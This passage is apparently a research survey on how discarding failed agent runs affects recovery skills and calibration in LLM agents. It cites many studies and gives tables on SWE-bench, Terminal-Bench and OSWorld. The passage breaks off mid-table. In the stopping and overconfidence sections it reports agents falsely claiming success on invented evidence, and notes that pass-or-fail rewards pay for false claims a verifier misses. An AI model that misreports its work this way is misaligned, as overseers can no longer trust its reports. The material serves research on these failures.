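Small repairs are common in successful runs. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the 610 successful runs contained at least one error that the agent later fixed. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. An agent trained to imitate the successful runs therefore sees many good reactions to error messages. Rules stricter than discarding failed runs, such as *VeriGraph*'s limit on failed code blocks, can remove these examples.

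Discarding failed runs removes some kinds of experience completely. The remaining runs contain no promising approaches that led nowhere, except those the agent backed out of in time. They also contain no runs in which the agent should have stopped and reported that the task couldn't be done. Even if the agent did exactly that, the run would fail a test for a finished task and be discarded.

### How failures unfold

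Many of the situations missing from the data when failed runs are dropped begin early and go unnoticed at first. In the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median run lasted 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The run could no longer be recovered by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16.

Agents often had less time to make a repair than those medians suggest. The gap between the decisive error and the point of no return, measured within each run, had a median of one step. There was no gap in 39% of the runs, but in 20% it was longer than ten steps.

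In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2, and the command failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project. Practice at responding to error messages could have helped only after the website was built. The agent needed to check which folder it was in before it started building.

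In 58% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption.

In this study, "past saving" means only that the agent did not recover after that point. A better agent might have recovered, so a state where one agent failed can still produce a useful training example if a stronger agent takes over.

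### Letting a stronger model take over

Lauffer and colleagues built training data by having a student model begin a coding task and an expert model take over after a random number of turns, up to 30. The expert was not told that another model had done the earlier work. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. They kept only runs that passed the tests, and they masked the student's turns.

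On SWE-bench Verified, training on this data improved on ordinary imitation of the expert by 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These are relative gains, so an agent that solved 35% of tasks would rise to about 40%. Only successful runs were kept throughout, so a developer can filter by outcome and still provide practice at recovery, as long as some of the kept runs include the student's own mistakes.

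As in the SWE-Gym experiment, training the student model on runs it had completed alone could make it significantly worse, even when every run had passed. The developers also had to remove runs with repetitive behaviour, such as taking the same action three times in a row.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original method. The student and teacher alternate at random within a run, and the teacher takes fewer turns as training goes on. At every turn the teacher also gives the action it would take, and the student trains on all of those actions with equal weight, whether or not the run succeeds. The student can therefore learn from failed runs without imitating the actions that caused the failure.

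Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 27.3% and 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best alternative. That alternative also trained on states the student had reached, guided by the teacher's probabilities, and it did better than fine-tuning on the teacher's passing runs. Both results suggest that training on states the student has reached helps, but constant advice from a stronger model also helps, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

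### Recoveries against ordinary successes

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this question most directly. Its agents operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line. Each task combines several smaller ones, and the correct value at every step is known, so the developers can trace a failure to the action that caused it.

The developers built the training set from several agents' failed runs, cutting each one off at or after the first serious mistake. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model they wanted to train, then tried to finish the task from there. It received a hint about which step was wrong, with more detail if it kept failing. If all its attempts failed, a stronger model tried once. The developers kept the first continuation that passed the verifier and removed the hint. The resulting 8,577 runs average 60 steps and show a mistake, its consequences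 and a repair, without any warning that something is wrong.

More training on similar tasks might help an agent whether or not the runs include mistakes, so Hu and colleagues also trained the same model on successful runs from the same tasks, matched for token count. The table shows the share of tasks that each version solved at least once in three runs. The first two columns cover runs that started from scratch, and the last covers runs that started from states in which the original model had already made a serious mistake.

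| Training data | MyPCBench | Odysseys | After a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 24.1% | 0.2% |
| Successful runs | 13.8% | 28.4% | 0.3% |
| Recovery runs | 24.5% | 34.9% | 1.9% |

Agents trained on recovery runs outscored those trained on successful runs by 10.7 points on MyPCBench and 6.5 points on Odysseys. The developers built the training set from smaller tasks in MyPCBench, so the gain there partly reflects familiarity. Odysseys consists of tasks on live websites outside the training environment.

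This is good evidence that an agent can learn more from a run containing a repaired mistake than from a clean success, but practice at recovery may not be the whole reason. The recovery runs concentrate on places where an agent had failed, so they may cover harder material than the successful runs. The hints also let the model produce solutions it might not have found alone.

The last column is much less encouraging. Recovery training raised the share of runs in which the agent noticed the earlier problem from 19.9% to 35.2%, compared with 23.6% for training on successes, but complete recovery remained rare. Noticing the mistake often isn't enough, since the six agents that Hu and colleagues tested completed the task 15.6% of the time when they noticed it and 12.2% of the time when they didn't.

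These figures are low partly because of how the developers chose the test cases. Every case comes from a run that failed, so a mistake that an agent noticed and repaired the first time never became a test. Kimi K3 solved 66.9% of the MyPCBench tasks from scratch but noticed at most 18.5% of the mistakes in its own failed runs. The second figure covers only mistakes it had already missed once, so its overall rate of noticing mistakes must be higher. The comparison between the two kinds of training data is fairer, because both versions of the model were tested on the same cases.

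### Practice on the agent's own failures

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to command-line agents and combined it with reinforcement learning. They let Qwen3.5-9B attempt tasks and saved the complete state of the machine after each failure. A stronger model then continued from that state. It was told that the attempt had failed, but not which tests it had failed. After removing recoveries that failed the tests, broke the task's rules or looped, they had about 10,000. They used 6,000 for supervised fine-tuning and the tasks from the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

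In each update of the reinforcement learning stage, eight groups of runs start from the beginning of a task, and two start from the state left by a recent failed run. Each group contains 16 attempts. The agent therefore practises recovering from the mistakes it currently makes, which change as it improves.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model scored 20.2%. Fine-tuning on the recoveries raised this to 25.8%, standard reinforcement learning reached 28.0%, and reinforcement learning that also starts from failures reached 34.8%. The difference between the last two scores is the most informative because both come from reinforcement learning, but it amounts to about six of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. The gain from fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it wasn't compared with fine-tuning on ordinary successes by the same stronger model.

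The agent also recovered more often than the one with standard training after every type of error that Xie and colleagues examined. It still recovered from no more than 32% of errors of any type except tool misuse.

*ReTerm* and *CUA-Recovery* train slightly different skills. The *ReTerm* agent is told at the start of each recovery that its previous attempt failed, so it practises diagnosis and repair. The *CUA-Recovery* model isn't told, so it must first detect that something is wrong. Detecting errors may be the scarcer skill, since many errors stay hidden for a long time.

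### Whose mistakes, and how many?

Some training sets already include mistakes that people made and corrected. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these are as useful as mistakes made by agents. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of 100,000 single steps of computer use. In three of the mixtures, 10,000 steps showed the agent or person noticing a mistake and responding to it. The scores are success rates on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks.

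| Ordinary steps | Responses to mistakes | Success rate | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Human | Human mistakes | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| Human | Agents' mistakes | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| Agents' | Agents' mistakes | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Replacing human mistakes with agents' mistakes added 2.7 points, more than three times the gain from first including human mistakes. One explanation is that people mostly make small slips, such as clicking in the wrong place, while agents more often misunderstand the plan or their progress. Agents' errors also take longer to become apparent. But the two sets were produced differently, so their written responses may also have differed in quality.

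More practice at recovery was not always better. The best mixture had 10% of the steps in the training data responding to a mistake. At 30%, the success rate fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. Bu and colleagues think too much of this material leads to pointless reflection, and their final agent occasionally wasted steps this way. A developer who compensates for success filtering by adding many recoveries could therefore make the agent worse. The best share probably depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, so 10% is not a general rule.

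### Does reinforcement learning already provide the practice?

The strongest objection to worrying about filtered data is that most current agents also go through reinforcement learning, where they make their own mistakes and earn a reward if they recover.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, provide good support for this. They placed a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations before and after reinforcement learning. In ordinary situations, the trained version chose the better action only 46.8% of the time in a programming environment and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a small grid game. When the previous action was a deliberately inserted mistake, it chose the better action 67.3% and 65.7% of the time. It also completed the task more often after these mistakes, succeeding 38.5% of the time in programming, compared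 with 22.9% before training, and 51.3% in the game, compared with 38.6%.

The model therefore mostly learned to recover when something went wrong. The average quality of its individual actions fell during training, even as it completed more tasks. Its advantage also shrank, and sometimes reversed, when it had few turns. An agent that relies on fixing its mistakes needs time to do so, and is a poor choice for work where mistakes can't be undone. The experiments used a small model and short tasks, so this tradeoff may differ for larger agents.

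Reinforcement learning gives agents practice at recovery only if failed runs stay in the update, and masking can remove them. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) notes that in group-based training, a group in which every attempt fails also has no effect on the model.

Rare recoveries are hard to learn because a group of attempts may not include one. If an agent recovers from a certain error 20% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. If it recovers 2% of the time, that falls to 28%. The untrained model in *CUA-Recovery* recovered so rarely that a group of 16 would contain a success at most about 1% of the time. Such an agent needs demonstrations before it can learn from its own attempts, and Xie and colleagues followed that order.

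Ordinary reinforcement learning is less efficient still, because its attempts start at the beginning of the task. An agent may reach a particular error in only one attempt out of 16, and the other 15 provide no information about how to repair it. This could explain why starting some groups from failures helped *ReTerm*. The objection is therefore partly right, because reinforcement learning teaches recovery mostly from errors that the agent encounters often and can already repair sometimes.

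### A missing skill or a missing habit?

Agents may know how to undo a mistake but not do it. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by computer-use agents, pushed them off course partway through, and checked whether each agent restored the earlier state. Agents rarely did this unprompted. When the instructions described that state and told them to return to it, their success rate rose more than tenfold.

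This suggests that agents are often able to recover but not inclined to, as one might expect from training on runs in which little went wrong. But the experiment did not vary the training data, so it can't show that filtering is the cause. Its definition of recovery is also narrow, since it excludes agents that repair the damage without first restoring the old state.

Going back seems to be worth learning. In another experiment, Bang and colleagues let an agent resume failed tasks from an earlier point in the same run. This worked better than starting again, even when they picked the point at random, and the advantage was largest when the agent had few retries. A failed run often contains useful progress, which an agent loses by starting over.

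### Learning when to stop

None of these methods teaches an agent to give up when it should. *CUA-Recovery* and *ReTerm* keep a recovery only if it completes the task, so they apply success filtering again at a later point in the run. Hu and colleagues drop a mistake from the training set if up to 24 attempts by the model and one by the stronger model all fail to repair it, so the set keeps only mistakes that one of the two models could repair.

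Agents seem to need practice at recovery. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent stopped soon after the point of no return in only 18%. In 24% it mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In 26% it claimed success based on invented evidence, usually starting at or after the point of no return.

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward doesn't correct this. An honest report of failure gets no reward, and neither does a false claim of success that the verifier catches, but a false claim that the verifier misses gets the full reward. A developer could give a small reward for stopping honestly, but stopping would then have a higher expected reward than continuing whenever the agent's chance of success was low enough, as with dropped runs. The agent would abandon some hard tasks that it could have solved, and the next round of training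 data would lack its successes on them.

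## Does training on successes make agents overconfident?

An agent that has to decide whether to continue, stop or ask for help needs to know how likely it is to succeed. If it learned its success rate from data without the failures, it would overestimate that rate. The size of the error in the data can be calculated, but it is much less clear whether the error carries over to the trained model. Overconfidence in agents also has other causes, and there seems to be no study that trains the same agent on filtered and unfiltered runs and compares its confidence.

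### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities of success agree with how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and states its chance of success in each:

| Stated chance | Runs | Successes | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 20% | 20 | 2 | 10% |

This agent is overconfident at every level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of runs in each row. Here it is 26 percentage points.

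The same agent is fairly good at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The agent's AUROC is 0.72, where random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, and the reverse is also possible. If it gave every run a 41% chance of success, its calibration error would be zero, because 41 of the 100 runs succeeded, but its estimates would be useless for choosing which runs to check.

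### How discarding failures changes the success rate

Let p be the true success rate, a the retention probability of a successful run, and b that of a failed one. Out of N runs, the data then contain Npa successes and N(1 − p)b failures. Dividing one by the other gives

odds of success in the data = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs succeed, and the developers keep all the successes and one failure in ten. The data then contain 300 successes and 70 failures, so the apparent success rate is 81%, while the actual rate is 30%. The table shows the apparent rate for other cases in which the developers keep every success.

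| True success rate | Half of failures kept | One failure in ten kept | No failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 100% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

As long as some failures remain in the data, harder tasks still have lower success rates. A model that learned these rates would be badly calibrated but could still rank the tasks correctly. Once all failures are removed, the only remaining evidence of difficulty is that hard tasks appear less often.

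The formula multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every task, which assumes that the chance of keeping a run depends only on its outcome. Many discard rules break this assumption. In the earlier example, dropping timeouts raised the odds of success by a factor of 4 on the hard task, where most runs timed out, but by a factor of only 1.2 on the easy one. A rule like that would make an agent most overconfident about long, difficult work.

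### How could the bias reach the model?

A model trained to imitate runs doesn't compute a success rate from them, so discarding failures can affect its confidence only by changing the words and choices it imitates.

The most direct route to overconfidence is through the agent's own predictions, such as a remark that an edit should fix the failing test. In successful runs, predictions that the task will succeed always come true. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that supervised fine-tuning makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, so its confidence is well calibrated if the data are representative. Filtered runs aren't representative of all runs, so their argument implies that training on them leads to overconfidence, though they did not test this inference.

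There is experimental evidence that agents can learn their success rate from complete data. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks and had it state, at every step, its chance of completing the task. The reward for each statement was

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when c equals the true chance. Training used failed runs as well as successful ones, and it cut the calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Rewarding only the correct format had no such effect.

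The agent's average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 6% of all steps came from successful runs, so Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning this base rate. An agent that can learn the true rate from complete data could plausibly learn an inflated rate from filtered data, but the experiment didn't test training on filtered data.

Agents may also learn overconfidence from the final message of each run. A successful run usually ends with the agent truthfully reporting that it has finished the job. A model that imitates only such runs may learn to end every run with that report, even when it has failed. Zhao and colleagues found invented evidence in a quarter of failed runs, which is consistent with this idea, but nobody has traced those false claims to filtered training data.

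Training without examples of giving up could also make an agent overconfident. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for stopping honestly in reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value c between 0 and 1 for a safe fallback such as answering "I don't know".

With c at 0.8, the most cautious setting, the share of AIME competition problems answered wrongly fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share answered correctly fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The cautious model was right about two-thirds of the time when it chose to answer, compared with about a fifth of the time for the model trained on success alone, if that model answered every problem.

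The intermediate reward was not enough by itself. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always went to the safe square once the reward for doing so was 0.3 or more. At 0.1, the agent almost stopped using it. Arora and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

The first term decreases without limit as success becomes rare, so if an agent always falls back, training keeps pushing it to try again. This is good evidence that a success-only reward encourages guessing and that developers can correct this. It doesn't show what happens when developers discard runs that ended with the agent honestly admitting failure.

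Agents have more difficulty learning when to ask for help from a single confidence score, because it doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the next action from uncertainty about what the user wants. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report the two separately and ask a question when the request seemed unclear. In household tasks, half of which deliberately lacked details, this raised F1 by 73% over a prompt that asked for one confidence score. F1 combines the share of unclear requests that the agent queried with the share of its queries that were justified. The method uses only prompting, so the models could already recognise some unclear requests. As with recovery, agents may have the ability but not be in the habit of using it.

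### How overconfident are coding agents?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured overconfidence in three models among the strongest at the start of 2026. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that typically involve several files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. It could read the code but not run it. Before the attempt it had only the task description, during the attempt it also had the run so far, and afterwards it had the finished patch.

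| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After an attempt, Gemini had the widest gap between predicted and actual success, at 77% and 22%. Estimates made after the attempt also separated successes from failures poorly, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made beforehand were slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the agent had less information then. The difference could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the agent from how hard the task is. Confidence fell during most GPT and Claude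 runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the fall did not help predict failure.

The last row comes from a prompt that told the agent to find problems in the patch before giving an estimate. This lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad patches, so the prompt did not help it tell them apart. Gemini's fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Those two models may have found real faults, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

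The experiment shows that these agents were overconfident, but not that discarding runs caused it, because it compared finished models and did not vary their training. Some results also fit the base-rate explanation poorly. If Claude had simply learned an inflated success rate, its estimates should have been too high throughout the run, but they were too low three-quarters of the way through. The prompt at that stage asked about signs of confusion, so its wording may have affected the estimates as much as anything the model had learned about its success rate.

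### Other causes of overconfidence

Models also overestimate themselves on tasks that involve no agent run. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 single-step Python problems. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Claude models seemed to be getting less overconfident over time, while GPT and Llama models showed no trend. Discarded agent runs probably don't explain overconfidence on such short problems, though developers may have filtered other training data in a similar way.

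Training on human preferences can make a model overconfident even when no failed runs have been discarded. In this method, a reward model scores answers in place of human judges. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. A model trained to increase those scores therefore learns to sound certain.

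Reinforcement learning on correct answers may have a similar effect, because it keeps shifting probability towards whichever answers receive slightly more reward. Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its calibration error from 16.3 points to 3.4. But group-based reinforcement learning and training on pairs of better and worse answers both made its confidence less reliable.

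That result also weakens the case against success filtering. For the mathematics and trivia tasks, Xie and colleagues kept only the model's correct solutions, yet its calibration improved. The training data also included exercises in judging whether an answer was correct. Leaving out wrong solutions may do little harm to calibration if the model is separately trained to judge answers.

Fine-tuning has no consistent effect on confidence. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), calibration in text generation got worse in 112 of 216 combinations of training set-up and confidence measure, and better in the other 104. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of poor calibration. Synthetic data often consist of model outputs that passed a filter, so this explanation may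 partly overlap with survivorship bias.

Overconfidence can survive later training, whatever its origin. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three models. In less than 5% of cases, the models stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning adjusts each confidence value roughly in proportion to how often the model uses it, so it does little to teach a model to express doubt if the model almost never does so already, even when the reward would favour it.

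### The closest test of filtering

In the same work, Wang and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a direct test, in mathematics rather than agent work. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to solve problems and then state its confidence in the answer. Its own earlier responses supplied the training data, with the stated confidence replaced by

target = 0.5 × success rate on that question + 0.5 × result of that response

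where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The versions in the table differ in what the model learned from its wrong responses.

| Training data | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 34.4 points | 0.72 | 59.3% |
| Correct responses only | 17.0 points | 0.78 | 59.9% |
| All responses, including wrong solutions | 16.9 points | 0.77 | 58.5% |
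| Correct solutions, but confidence from all responses | 14.2 points | 0.80 | 58.5% |

The best version masked the wrong solutions but still trained the model to express doubt after them. Discarding the wrong responses left the calibration error almost 3 points higher and made the ranking slightly worse. Keeping them and training the model to imitate their solutions was no better than discarding them.

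This probably understates the harm from ordinary success filtering. Even when the model was trained only on correct responses, the targets included each question's success rate, so they still carried information about failures. If the model solved a question 20% of the time, a correct response had a target of 60%. Ordinary filtering keeps only successful runs and doesn't label them with a success rate.

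A separate comparison in the same work included a version trained on correct responses, with targets that measured how often the model gave similar responses. Its AUROC was 0.58, lower than before training. Filtering may not be the cause, because the targets measured consistency rather than correctness and this version trained for half as many steps as the others.

### Correcting the estimates

Developers who know the retention probabilities can reverse the shift. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula gives

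corrected log-odds = log-odds in the data − log(a/b)

In the example with an apparent success rate of 81%, the log-odds are 1.46 and log(a/b) is log 10, or 2.30. Subtracting gives −0.85, the log-odds of the true rate of 30%. If the developers kept no failures, b is zero and the correction is impossible, so even a small random sample of failures is valuable, whether or not the agent trains on it. When the outcomes of some discarded runs are unknown, the developers can only put bounds on the correction.

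Using the same correction for all tasks also gives wrong estimates when retention depends on more than the outcome. In the timeout example, with equal numbers of runs on each task, a/b is about 3.1 overall. Applying that figure to both tasks would put the easy task at 74% instead of 88%, and the hard task at 25% instead of 20%.

Developers can recalibrate an agent's estimates without knowing a and b. They collect new runs without discarding any, compare the stated probabilities with the results, and fit a rule that adjusts the probabilities to match the results. A common choice is Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset. If the scores are log-odds, subtracting log(a/b) is the special case with a slope of one and a known offset. Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT's post-attempt estimates from 42 points to 1, whereas the bug-finding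 prompt reduced it to 30.

But stretching or shifting every estimate doesn't change their order, so GPT's AUROC would still be 0.58. Most of its recalibrated estimates would be close to 35%, which is useful for predicting how many of 100 tasks will succeed but not for deciding which patches to review.

Training an agent on its own successes and failures can improve the ranking too. Before Hathidara's training, 49% of the agent's most confident early steps (the top tenth of estimates from the first three steps) belonged to successful runs. Afterwards, 56–66% did. On ALFWorld, most of the gain came from recognising sooner which tasks it would fail, and the agent got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent might know which tasks to hand to a person, but not when to abandon a run that has gone wrong. On TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the agent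 did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task early in a run.

Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model to predict whether its runs succeed. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculated 48 features from the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to its words throughout a run. These include how the model's certainty changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and how high it was at the beginning and end. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then turned the features into a probability of success. This worked with only a few hundred labelled runs.

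On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the agent's stated confidence had a calibration error of 66 points, compared with 3 for the separate predictor. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the predictor mainly corrected the overall level of confidence. The improvement was more useful on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the error fell from 45 points to 10 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71.

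A predictor can have the same base-rate problem as an agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. It ranked runs as well as a predictor trained on the harder exam, but its calibration error was 50 points. They attribute this to differences in how agents reason about multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A lower success rate on the harder exam could also explain why the ranking was good but the calibration was poor. A predictor trained on filtered runs would probably fail in a similar way.

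Training on a wider range of tasks improved calibration. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, a predictor trained on seven other datasets had a calibration error of 12 points, compared with 14 for one trained on GAIA itself. The GAIA-trained predictor was better at ranking runs, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.65.

These predictors need the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Developers who can inspect the model's internal activity may get better predictions. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), methods based on that activity gave the best ranking in all nine combinations of model and environment, ahead of the method from Zhang and colleagues. Both kinds of predictor learn by comparing successful runs with failed ones, so developers need to store failed runs and their results even if the agent never trains on them.

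## Do agents improve when failed runs are kept in the training data?

Results are mixed. Keeping failed runs in supervised fine-tuning helped in two projects on command-line agents, while discarding them helped in several others. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the projects differ in too many ways for either set of results to refute the other.

Early evidence favoured discarding failed runs. In *AgentTuning* (2023), Llama 2 did better after training on filtered runs than on unfiltered ones. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) found the largest benefit from keeping failed runs while training Nemotron-Terminal, a family of command-line agents, in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*. *Terminal-World* reports a smaller benefit.

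In three other projects, filtering helped or made little difference. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Terminal-Universe*, 2026) rebuilt the environments of old runs and had a strong model attempt new tasks in them. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (*Dockerless*, 2026) trained a verifier that judges a patch by reading the code repository, without running tests. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) covers agents that operate websites.

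The table compares training sets that include failed runs with filtered sets. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are successive generations of open models from Alibaba. Scores are the percentage of benchmark tasks solved.

| Study | Model trained | Source of the runs | Filter keeps | Runs, unfiltered / filtered | Benchmark | Score, unfiltered / filtered | Same size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Passes | 264,207 / 83,448 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4 / 5.1 | No |
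| *Terminal-World* | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Passes | 2,300 / 2,300 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4 / 10.1 | Yes |
| *Terminal-World* | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Passes | 2,300 / 2,300 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 18.0 / 15.7 | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, simpler tasks | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.7-Max | Passes | 35,100 / 25,400 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56.0 / 56.4 | No |
| Wu and colleagues, harder tasks | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.7-Max | Passes | 7,100 / 3,500 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 53.2 / 55.4 | No |
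| Zeng and colleagues, random set | Qwen3.5-9B | OpenHands agent | Top-scoring quarter | 4,000 / 4,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.2 / 60.6 | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues, whole pool | Qwen3.5-9B | OpenHands agent | Top-scoring quarter | 16,000 / 4,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.8 / 60.6 | No |
| *Structured Distillation* | Qwen3.5-9B | "Pro" teacher model | Runs a judge model accepts | 2,999 / 2,322 | WebArena | 37.0 / 41.5 | No |

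A developer with a fixed pool of runs can decide whether to train on all of them by comparing an agent trained on the whole pool with one trained on only the filtered subset. Testing whether a failed run is less useful for training than a successful one requires sets of equal size, because a larger, unfiltered set may produce the better agent only because it contains more data. If the smaller, filtered set produces the better agent, the result is more convincing because that agent had less data.

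### Where keeping failures helped

Pi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt many synthetic command-line tasks, then trained Qwen3-8B on different subsets of the runs. Qwen3-8B scored 12.4% when trained on all 264,207 runs, 6.7% when trained on the 104,603 that DeepSeek had completed, and 5.1% when trained on the 83,448 that passed the tests. Without this training, it scored 2.5%. They argue that strict filtering discards too much data, and that failed runs expose the model to realistic errors and attempts at recovery.

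Most of the loss came from dropping incomplete runs, which lowered the score by 5.7 points. Also dropping the completed runs that failed lowered it by another 1.7 points, or between one and two of the benchmark's 89 tasks. If every successful run was also complete, incomplete runs make up 88% of what the success filter removed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about incomplete runs than about completed runs that failed.

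*Terminal-World* controlled for dataset size. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted 5,723 tasks once each and passed about 40% of them, leaving roughly 2,300 successes. The developers trained one version of each model on these successes and another on a dataset reduced to the same size. The table shows the scores, with the number of tasks solved in brackets.

| Training data | Runs | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
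| All runs | 5,700 | 15.7% (14) | 21.3% (19) |
| Reduced dataset | 2,300 | 12.4% (11) | 18.0% (16) |
| Successes only | 2,300 | 10.1% (9) | 15.7% (14) |
| All runs, with failures penalised | 5,700 | 9.0% (8) | 14.6% (13) |

*Terminal-World* doesn't specify how the developers chose the reduced dataset. If they drew it at random, it held about 900 successes and 1,400 failures, and replacing those failures with successes made the agent slightly worse. The developers say this is because failed runs cover harder tasks and contain more error correction.

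The last row comes from reversing the training loss on failed runs, so that the model becomes less likely to repeat any action in them. This did slightly worse than dropping the failures, by one task at each model size. The developers point out that penalising a whole failed run also suppresses the many correct steps in it. The reversed loss may also do harm because it has no lower limit. The ordinary loss for an action with probability p is −log p, which cannot fall below zero, but the reversed loss is log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. Training can therefore keep suppressing an action that the model has almost stopped choosing.

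Penalising failures isn't always harmful. Reinforcement learning also penalises them, but it uses the model's own recent runs and usually scores them relative to other attempts at the same task.

### Where filtering helped

Wu and colleagues tested success filtering on two kinds of task. The simpler tasks involve one codebase, and Qwen3.7-Max passed 72% of them. The harder tasks require the agent to study one codebase and use what it learns to change another, and Qwen3.7-Max passed 49%. Although filtering removed half of the runs, it made almost no difference on the simpler tasks and added 2.2 points on the harder ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for harder tasks.

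Zeng and colleagues started with 16,000 runs in which a coding agent lacked the software needed to test its patches. Their verifier writes a few questions about whether a patch is correct, sends separate agents to look for the answers in the repository, and turns the evidence into a score. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 4,000 runs with the highest scores and evaluated it on three sets of software tasks.

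| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
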